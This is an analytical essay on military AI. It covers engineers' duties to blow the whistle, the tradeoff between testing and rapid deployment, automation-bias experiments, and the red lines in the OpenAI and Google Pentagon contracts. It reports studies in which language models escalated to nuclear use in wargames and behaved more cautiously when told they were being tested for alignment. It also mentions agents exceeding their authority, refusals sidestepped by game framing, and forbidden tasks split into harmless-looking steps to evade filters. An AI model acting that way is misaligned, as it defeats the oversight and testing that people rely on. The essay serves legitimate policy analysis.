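| The papers are false, but nobody has evidence of a fault | No permission to go public yet, on the strict wording | Duty to disclose |
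| Earlier trials prove a dangerous fault, and disclosure would stop the delivery | Duty, once internal channels have failed | Duty |
| Earlier trials prove the fault, but disclosure would probably change nothing | Permission only | Duty |
| A colleague on an unrelated product finds the proof, and disclosure would stop the delivery | Duty, once internal channels have failed | No duty, because her work does not contribute |

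Kline thinks that Davis's three paradoxes rest on misunderstandings. He mainly objects that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when a company loses jobs and reputation as a result. People presumably accept those losses because they care more about preventing harm than about whether the whistleblower is complicit. This is a good reason to keep De George's theory, but not to reject Davis's altogether. The colleague in the last row should speak up because she can save lives, and the engineer has the further reason that the work is hers.

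Both theories also allow smaller steps. De George's conditions concern going public, but the engineer can ask her manager to correct the papers, and then tell the Pentagon official who oversees the contract. That official has a right to know what the department is buying and can order the test.

### What secrecy law changes

An engineer who gives a newspaper details of a classified tool may be committing a crime. The US Espionage Act prohibits giving national defence information to people who are not entitled to receive it, and courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public interest. Another US law protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals if they report certain wrongdoing to an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a member of Congress or an official who oversees the contract. It covers violations of law related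 to a contract and substantial dangers to public health or safety, but it does not allow anyone to give classified details to a person without clearance.

Secrecy makes it harder to meet De George's conditions. Most impartial observers lack the clearance to examine the engineer's evidence, and publicity could show an enemy how to fool the tool. Secrecy also gives her more channels to exhaust, since she can still go to an inspector general after her company's board has ignored her. Secrecy matters less to a duty based on complicity, because she can end her part in the deception by telling a cleared official.

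The official channels may fail, particularly if the Pentagon chose to skip the test. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls leaking classified information a form of "political vigilantism", but thinks it can be justified if the leaker acts within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. Leaking news of one skipped test would rarely meet this standard while an inspector general could still act. Leaking a secret policy of fielding untested targeting tools might meet it, because voters cannot debate a policy they don't know about.

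*Automated Active Response Weaponry* applies ACM's code of ethics to a fictional contractor that agrees to add lethal force to its autonomous vehicles. Several engineers resign and plan to speak publicly, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM judges that the engineers are justified in breaking the agreements but must accept the consequences, and that the company is justified in suing. These judgments are compatible, since someone can have a good reason to break a promise and still owe compensation. But a duty to pay damages doesn't imply that an engineer should also accept years in prison under a law that ignores her reasons.

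Engineers serving in the military have fewer options. The NSPE board considers following one's conscience a fundamental human right that no civil or military authority can take away. But it recognises that they generally cannot resign or report to an outside body, and have to raise concerns through the chain of command.

### Voice, exit and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman developed his theory of protest partly by asking why the Nigerian railways' service stayed poor even though lorries competed for their freight. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways had lost their most forceful critics. Their departure put little pressure on the railways to improve, because the state covered the losses.

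Hirschman added loyalty to exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means protesting from inside. Loyalty is an attachment that stops people from leaving at the first disappointment, and so gives protest time to work. A loyal member can still threaten to leave, and the threat makes the protest more effective.

Departures can weaken an engineering team's protests in the same way. Suppose six of a company's thirty engineers would object to dropping a test, but five of them resign over another dispute. The next manager who wants to drop a test will face one objector. If the company then recruits people who have no such concerns, it may become less careful without anyone deciding that it should.

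Hirschman also saw dangers in staying. He observed that officials who doubted the Vietnam War could become recognised in-house critics, which eased their consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Some people also stay because they believe things would be worse without them, a belief that grows stronger as the policy deteriorates. An engineer can guard against this by deciding early what would make her leave.

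Resigning quietly also has risks. In *Flight is Also Risky*, Unger (1999) tells a fictional story with nearly the same facts as NSPE's case about the cheaper test. The engineer resigns without reporting the company. Three years later, another employee exposes the deception, and prosecutors charge the engineer with complicity. They eventually drop the charges, but by then the affair has cost him tens of thousands of dollars. The targeting engineer would face a similar moral difficulty if she left without telling anyone, because the military would still be relying on her tool and on false papers. She should at least tell someone who can correct the papers.

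### Refusing all weapons research

The engineer in the invented case accepts that targeting tools can be legitimate and objects to the way her company delivered one. The philosopher John Forge goes much further. In *Designed to Kill*, he argues that nobody should do weapons research, for roughly these reasons:

1. Weapons are means of harming people, so anyone who designs a weapon provides the means to harm.
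2. Providing such means requires a justification, as harming people does.
3. The justification would have to be that the weapon prevents greater harm.
4. A design outlasts the war for which it was made. Other people can copy, sell and improve it, so the designer cannot know that it will prevent more harm than it causes.

Mikhail Kalashnikov's rifle illustrates the last point. He designed it to defend the Soviet Union, and it went on to arm soldiers, militias and criminals around the world. Someone can accept the argument without being a pacifist, because it concerns designing new weapons, and a country under attack could still fight with the ones it has.

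The argument applies to the targeting engineer, whose tool exists to help people carry out attacks. It applies less clearly to someone who trained the underlying general-purpose language model, because that model was not designed to harm anyone. Adapting such a model to choose targets is much closer to weapons research than adapting it to handle payroll.

Forge demands more certainty than we usually expect. Someone designing an air-defence missile for a city under bombardment has good reason to think it will save lives, even though an aggressor may one day copy the missile to protect an invading army. Refusing also has consequences nobody can foresee. If conscientious people stopped designing weapons while aggressive states continued, the people those states attacked could suffer as a result.

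The opposing view is that weapons work can be a duty. Karp and Zamiska base this duty on what engineers owe their country. Perhaps a better basis is what people owe to those in danger. If an engineer could make a weapon less likely to hit civilians or endanger soldiers, and few others could do the work, people might die because she refused. In *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, NSPE's board makes a milder version of this point, suggesting that staying on a project may be the most effective way for an engineer to save lives.

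A country's need for weapons engineers doesn't oblige every engineer to become one, just as its need for surgeons doesn't oblige every capable student to study medicine. In the munitions case, an engineer works on equipment for loading live shells and missiles, which protects the people handling them and also makes the weapons more effective. The engineer promises to finish the current job and asks for a transfer to a team that does not work on munitions. The board found this ethical, and also found it ethical to decline such work as a matter of conscience. It did not judge whether the objection to weapons was correct.

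ACM also makes a professional's own ethical judgment "the final guide" on whether to take an assignment. Neither ACM nor NSPE promises that an engineer who refuses will keep her job. NSPE's board hopes her employer can transfer her, but expects that she will have to resign if it cannot. That is fair if the company told her what the work was when it hired her. If it hired her to build a medical product and then moved her to targeting, it should try harder to find her another post.

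### Unelected, partly informed and far from the front

Engineers, like Amodei, are unelected, and critics can fairly ask why their consciences should shape defence policy. But an engineer, like a supplier, needs less authority to refuse to take part than to control the customer's policy. If she declines to work on a targeting tool, her company can assign someone else, and elected officials can still decide to buy it. She may argue as a citizen that the Pentagon should never use such a tool, but her job gives her no special right to impose that policy.

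Staff who jointly demand that their company cancel a contract are harder to classify. They are trying to control what the company sells, which affects the military more than one person's refusal does, especially if there is no other supplier. But management can still say no, and the military can look for another supplier. An engineer who secretly changes the tool so that it overlooks targets she disapproves of has gone too far, because she has imposed her own policy on soldiers without their knowledge and deceived them in much the same way that her manager deceived the Pentagon.

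An engineer who reports the dropped test does not undermine the authority of elected government. The officials responsible for the weapon believe that the company has tested it, and her report lets them make their decision knowing that the test was dropped.

Engineers also have incomplete information. On a classified project, the military may have run its own version of the test without telling the company, or may intend to use the tool only where there are no civilians. This is a good reason to ask questions before accusing anyone, and a strong objection to judging a military operation from a few details. It is a much weaker objection to an engineer's report that a test did not take place, because she is better placed to know this than the officer who will use the tool.

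The last objection is that soldiers may end up with worse tools. If an experienced engineer leaves a project that protects troops, her replacement may take months to learn the work, and troops may be in danger in the meantime. She can reduce the harm by raising her objection early, finishing urgent safety work and handing over properly, as the engineer in the munitions case offered to do. She has no obligation to help deliver a tool with false paperwork, because the soldiers who receive it will also bear the risk if it fails. Waiting a few weeks for the test could well be safer for them, unless the tool they already have is known to be worse.

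## Does earlier deployment make a country safer?

Supporters of fast deployment believe that delay usually does more harm than imperfect systems do. Whether this is true of a particular system depends on a few quantities, which a hypothetical example can show.

Suppose a new system would save two lives a month, and testing it properly would delay it by six months, so 12 lives would be lost to the delay. Without the testing, the system has a 2% chance each month of a grave failure, such as a strike on the wrong building. Testing cuts that chance to 0.5%, which prevents an average of 0.36 failures over 24 months of service. Testing would then save an average of 14.4 lives if each failure kills 40 people, but only 7.2 if each kills 20. It saves more lives than the delay loses if a failure kills more than about 33 people.

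Other assumptions matter as much as the death toll:

| Version of the invented example | Lives that testing saves | Lives that delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 40 deaths per failure | 14.4 | 12 |
| 20 deaths per failure | 7.2 | 12 |
| The military replaces the system after 6 months | 3.6 | 12 |
| Fixes made during use cut the risk to 0.5% after a year anyway | 7.2 | 12 |
| The same test takes two months | 14.4 | 4 |

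Early replacement helps the case for speed. If the Pentagon does install new models within 30 days of release, each may be used only briefly, and a six-month test of each would make little sense. Supporters of safeguards would then have to propose faster tests, or tests of the parts that stay the same between models.

The example treats all deaths alike, although the 12 people who die during the delay may be soldiers and the victims of a failure may be civilians. It also leaves out wars that early deployment might prevent or that a failure might start. These could outweigh everything else, but nobody can defensibly estimate either effect.

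### What speed has gained so far

Some of the best evidence of a gain comes from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for identifying targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) summarises earlier research on its use by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The paper also reports that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but this may be the saving in labour restated as a saving in time, since the two staffs differ by the same factor. In the war with Iran, according to press reports cited in the paper, Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

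These are large gains in speed and labour, but they do not show how many lives Maven saved. Faster targeting can save lives by destroying a missile launcher before it fires, but it can also lead to deaths by leaving less time to check what is in a building. Including Maven in the calculation would require knowing how many attacks it prevented and how often its targets were wrong compared with the larger staff's. The comparison with the Iraq cell suggests that quality did not fall, but Kahn and colleagues give no error rates.

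Maven is also an odd example of rapid deployment. Google left the original project in 2018, so the Pentagon had been working on this kind of software for at least eight years when the war with Iran began. That record is better evidence for improving a system through long use than for fielding a model a month after its release.

Ukraine has a much stronger reason to hurry, because it is fighting an invasion and every month of delay does immediate harm. It uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions, and its defence ministry says that Delta now operates at every level of its forces. There appears to be no good public estimate of how many lives these systems have saved. The estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties covers drones in general, so it is little help in judging the effect of the AI in some of them.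 Even a reliable figure for Ukraine would not apply directly to a country at peace, which loses far fewer lives to each month of delay and gets much less feedback from the field.

Public evidence on China's military AI is thinner still. China is experimenting with AI in its command structures, as are Russia and the United States, partly to shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it. INSS describes rival states' plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI supports operations of every kind. Both accounts show what rivals want to do, but not how well their systems work. American intelligence agencies presumably know more, and an official could fairly claim to have seen evidence the public has not. But outsiders can't check that claim, and the argument from rivalry depends heavily on it.

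The Pentagon may also be making it harder to measure how much AI helps. Hegseth's January memorandum, as quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), orders a funding review of exercises and experiments "that do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". If commanders stop running exercises without AI to protect their budgets, the department will have fewer of them to compare with exercises that use it.

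### How much of the delay is testing

Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, reports that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. A six-month delay is therefore realistic, but much of that time may have little to do with finding serious failures.

He gives the example of an AI tool that the Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not even have to look at the Air Force's results. The services have no joint standard for how large a test sample must be, which statistical methods are acceptable, or which enemy attacks a test must simulate. The Army can also require a separate assessment when a model moves from an office network to the field. That check is easier to justify, because a system that works with a good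 connection may fail without one.

Courtney recommends a certification process that lets one service accept another's evidence by default. In the invented example, cutting the delay from six months to two without weakening the test would save eight lives, and supporters of safeguards would have no reason to object. The Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created could help, but it handles obstacles one at a time and could also waive a useful test. Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make it even harder to test both quickly and well.

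### When people trust the machine too much or too little

A person who reviews an AI system's advice can lower the chance of a grave failure only if they notice when the advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment on how people respond to such advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

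Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly hidden images. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

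People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them more careful.

However, switching to follow the advice was often sensible, because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The experiment supports the claim that reliance varies with experience better than it supports any estimate of how often a trained operator would approve a bad target.

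To study people closer to military users, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the other group.

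Both groups also failed to switch to a correct answer in about 45% of trials, which the researchers treat as unjustified distrust of AI. This figure probably overstates distrust, because they counted anyone who kept their original answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who already agreed with it. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

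A more worrying result for rushed deployment is that cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they called it still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary service it would be, because testing normally makes a system better. In the experiment, though, the label had no connection with whether the advice was correct. If a company delivers a targeting tool with papers that falsely list all tests as complete, soldiers may therefore check it less carefully.

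More reliable systems can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A system that rarely fails may still be the better choice, but its users are less likely to catch its failures.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

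A model that advises on strategy could also fail by recommending escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal, which could be a bluff, and a private action. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that model was told.

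- Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games.
- Three all-out nuclear wars occurred. Gemini chose one of them, and the accident rule turned lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into the other two.
- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession or surrendering.
- After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

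GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in the scenarios.

These percentages do not estimate the chance that a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The game rewarded gaining territory, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. He reports no games in which people played under the same rules, and people might also have escalated when all they could lose was a game. The effect of deadlines is more useful to a military buyer, because real crises often come with deadlines and a test without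 them would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was in the games that had them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a wargame between the United States and China in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. It also cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. A staff officer who asks once could therefore get a recommendation that the same model would not repeat.

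Refusals can also depend on wording. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models declined to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when researchers asked them directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Military planners often work through hypothetical scenarios, so they could get round such a refusal without meaning to.

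### Failures outside the laboratory

Accidents with older systems show that people can die when crews trust automation too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The systems made errors, and established practice had encouraged crews to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result and shot the airliner down. A more accurate system would not have prevented this unless the crew had trusted it.

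AI agents add the risk that a system will act outside the limits its users set. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The companies were also proposing ways to keep their federal contracts, so they had a commercial reason to present the problem as manageable.

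Incidents of this kind matter to the Pentagon because Hegseth wants AI agents to help manage battles. One incident can prove that an agent can exceed its authority, but to estimate how often this will happen, one would also need to know how many similar agents had completed similar tasks without trouble. Keeping the new measures secret may stop hostile users from learning how to defeat them, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the risk has fallen.

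The deadliest case that people have linked to military AI is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. An American Tomahawk missile hit the school, and more missiles struck close by. The attack killed 156 people, including 120 children, and injured 95.

The public record does not establish what part AI played, if any. It does not show whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, whether either misidentified it, or whether anyone relied on their output when approving the attack. The strike fell within the 24 hours in which, according to Kane and Chaudhry, Claude and Maven helped generate roughly 1,000 targets. That overlap is a good reason to investigate, but it is not evidence that AI caused the deaths.

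The answer matters for policy because different causes need different remedies. If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a military site, model testing alone might not have prevented the strike, but requiring recent images of each target might have. If a model misread correct information, better testing could have helped. If an officer had enough information to notice the mistake but too little time, the remedy would be a slower pace or more staff.

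Whatever its cause, the strike shows how many people a single targeting error can kill. If a grave failure in the invented example killed 156 people, testing would save about 56 lives over two years, compared with the 12 lost to delay. A typical AI failure may be less deadly, but a military should consider the worst plausible failure of a targeting system as well as the usual one.

### What laboratory results can tell a military

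The calculation assumes that testers can measure how often a system will fail in service. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Chupilkin asked 20 current models to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt forecast whether the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost would be high or low. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

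The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when that sentence was present, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Their apparent priorities also changed, from the chance of success having the most influence on 17 models without the sentence to civilian deaths having the most influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Their concern for civilians showed no clear general increase.

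Chupilkin's study shows that a model's behaviour in an obvious test can be a poor predictor of its behaviour elsewhere. However, the study was not preregistered, the extra sentence was unusually blunt, and the scenarios contained no operational detail. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. In the invented example, testers might report that the risk had fallen to 0.5% even though part of the fall came from the model's response to being tested. Testing would then save fewer lives than they thought, and a commander might trust the system too much.

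The direction of a laboratory effect is more likely to hold in military use than its size. Training and experience probably affect how officers use AI advice, but the error rates from a ten-second aircraft quiz do not apply to a headquarters at war. Those rates come from the five easier rounds, in which cadets could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. An officer reviewing a target may have no quick way to find the right answer. The cadet study also did not test whether people miss a danger because the machine has failed to raise an alarm. Payne's results are a good reason to test models under time pressure, but they do not justify predictions of how often models would cause a nuclear war.

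A better test would give a model real operational data while officers did the same work without seeing its output. Nobody would act on its recommendations, and testers could later compare its errors with the officers'. The model would also be less likely to behave as if it were being tested. The trial would not show how officers behave once they rely on the system, so the military would also need a limited period of supervised use.

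### When one side's haste prompts the other's

Even a country that would prefer to test may rush because it expects a rival to rush. Suppose two countries face the choice in the original example, with 40 deaths per failure. A country that tests loses an average of 16.8 lives, 12 to delay and 4.8 to later failures, compared with 19.2 lives lost to failures if it rushes. Suppose also that a six-month lead means ten fewer deaths for the country ahead and ten more for the country behind. The table shows the first country's expected deaths.

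| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country tests | 16.8 | 26.8 |
| Country rushes | 9.2 | 19.2 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. But if both rush, neither gains a lead, and each loses 19.2 lives instead of the 16.8 it would lose if both tested. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work Payne draws on, studied a related problem called the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another and lead it to respond.

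Rivalry does not always justify rushing, however. If a failure killed 100 people in the same example, testing would save 24 more lives than would be lost to the delay, so a lead worth ten lives would not justify skipping the tests. The argument from rivalry is therefore weaker for systems whose failures are very deadly, unless a lead in those systems is also worth much more.

The two countries could do better by agreeing to test, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. That is difficult with software, because one country can change it without the other seeing. INSS warns that rivalry can make military organisations less willing to evaluate new technology thoroughly, though this is a judgment and not a measurement. A country that overestimates how fast its rival is fielding untested systems, as the United States might with China, may also skip tests to match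 a rival that is still carrying them out.

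## Do red lines hold once a contract is signed?

A company that supplies AI to the military can have trouble checking how its customer uses it, much as rival states have trouble checking each other's software. Once a model is running on a classified network, few people outside the Pentagon can see what Pentagon staff ask it to do. A red line can then fail even if both sides signed in good faith, because they may interpret it differently and a breach may go unnoticed.

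Four things give a limit its force:

- The wording has to make clear which uses it rules out.
- Someone who would object to a breach has to be able to find out about it.
- Technical control lets the supplier block a forbidden use instead of complaining afterwards.
- The supplier needs a remedy that it would actually use.

### What OpenAI signed

On 28 February, the day after the signing, OpenAI set out three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They barred the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for "high-stakes automated decisions" such as those in a social credit system. OpenAI claimed the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's.

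OpenAI's published clauses are narrower than these red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's weapons directive does not require a person to approve each attack. If a weapon has passed the senior reviews and picks its own targets after launch, the clause may well allow OpenAI's model to direct it, although the red line would not. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness because it covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

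The contract banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with a list of existing laws. The digital-rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Because the ban covered only "private" information, location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers would have remained available, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out. The original clause therefore missed the main problem Amodei had raised, since he had warned about such purchases the day before OpenAI signed.

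### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

After a public backlash, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published an added clause, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including the use of commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Nobody had formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

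The amendment was a real improvement because it covers purchased data and, by omitting the word "mass", could protect one American as well as millions. It also makes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic harder to understand, since the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept a written limit on surveillance. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's wording gives the Pentagon more discretion.

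Much of that room comes from the word "intentionally". American agencies that monitor foreigners also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and EFF notes that the government has for years called this collection incidental. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone who has contacted a suspect abroad, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could deny intentional surveillance because the analyst did not set out to watch Americans, but it would still have the profiles. Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same issue about large datasets.

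Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". Tillipman thinks the contract needs either a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products or rules for handling them. Such rules could require staff to delete or mask the 300 profiles. Some qualifier is reasonable, because otherwise the Pentagon would breach the contract whenever an American's name turned up unexpectedly in a report on a foreign target. But the published wording fails to distinguish honest accidents from predictable by-products.

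In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" mainly means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause also appears to leave out people who live in the country on temporary visas or without papers.

### Existing law as the standard

OpenAI's clauses rely on existing law, and the government is usually the first to decide what that law permits. EFF argues that the government has read surveillance law loosely enough to allow mass surveillance, and has fought to keep courts from ruling on it. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* repeats a similar criticism from an unnamed source in The Verge, who said OpenAI's terms allow whatever is "technically legal".

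OpenAI answers that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. It adds that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. That protection would be valuable because Trump ordered a rewrite of the weapons directive three months later.

The published text gives the claim only limited support. Tillipman observed in an earlier Washington Technology article, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), that the contract cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023. This suggests, but does not prove, that the parties meant that version. The date appears only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a new directive that required less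 human control might loosen that limit immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended "lawful" to refer to the law at the time of signing. OpenAI has not published the rest of the contract, which may make that intention binding.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some use. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, but it could sue over a breach of its own agreement. People rarely learn that the government has monitored them, so a company's ability to sue could help if the company learns of the breach.

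### Filters, the cloud and cleared staff

OpenAI's technical controls give it a better argument that its red lines will hold. It supplies the models only through the cloud and has "full discretion" over the filters it runs around them, which it calls its "safety stack". Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work alongside the Pentagon. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Tillipman thinks the filters may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens, whereas a legal dispute may take months or years.

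OpenAI relies mainly on cloud-only deployment to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons would need a model on the device itself. That is largely right for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a base-defence system with a dependable connection, because a model in the cloud could choose its targets. Cloud-only deployment also does nothing to prevent surveillance, which analysts can carry out from a desk.

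The filters and the staff therefore have the difficult job of catching surveillance. A request to sort a million location records can look the same whether the records belong to Americans or foreigners. A user can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless, or describe it as an exercise. Staff with security clearances may notice what a filter misses because they can know what a project is for. But OpenAI describes their job as helping the government, so they would have to report people they work with, and secrecy law limits whom they can tell.

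*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. A contract document dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

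The public clauses also leave open what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. OpenAI claims full discretion over its filters, but the contract permits all lawful purposes, and nobody outside has seen which provision prevails. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering filters as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. Altman told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If that is the company's real position, it can control the filters only as long as the Pentagon is willing to tolerate them.

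OpenAI's account is also awkward for the Pentagon, which excluded Anthropic partly because it feared that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic cannot change a model after the Pentagon has installed it, but OpenAI says it can update its filters while the military is using the system. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of interruption. That explanation fits the contract's wording better than it fits OpenAI's description of the technology. OpenAI may have less control than it claims, or the Pentagon may trust it not to use that control.

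### Records of a model that rarely refuses

The Intercept published a more damaging set of pages from the same lawsuit in September 2026. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, numbered P00003. The items OpenAI was to deliver include "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

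OpenAI and the Pentagon both call these pages a draft. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company had rejected the wording, that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and that OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's denial is narrower because it leaves open whether the phrase appeared in an earlier contract.

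The government's handling of the records made the matter harder to settle. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the site a few hours later to disregard that confirmation. Days later the lawyer wrote that it "was not the final version" and promised the correct document, but gave no firm date. The contract of 27 February has a section under the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted its text.

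These records show what somebody at the Pentagon wanted, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. The pages came from the government, but The Intercept has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which is a reason for some care with its framing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the site that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean that a supplier stops a model from declining a staff officer's ordinary questions while keeping separate filters for its red lines. Publishing the section on mission models would show which reading is right, at least for the final contract.

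### Google's agreement

Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed that the deal existed. Most of the known terms come from a report by The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) notes that Reuters summarised the terms but could not verify them.

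According to that report, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used" for bulk surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

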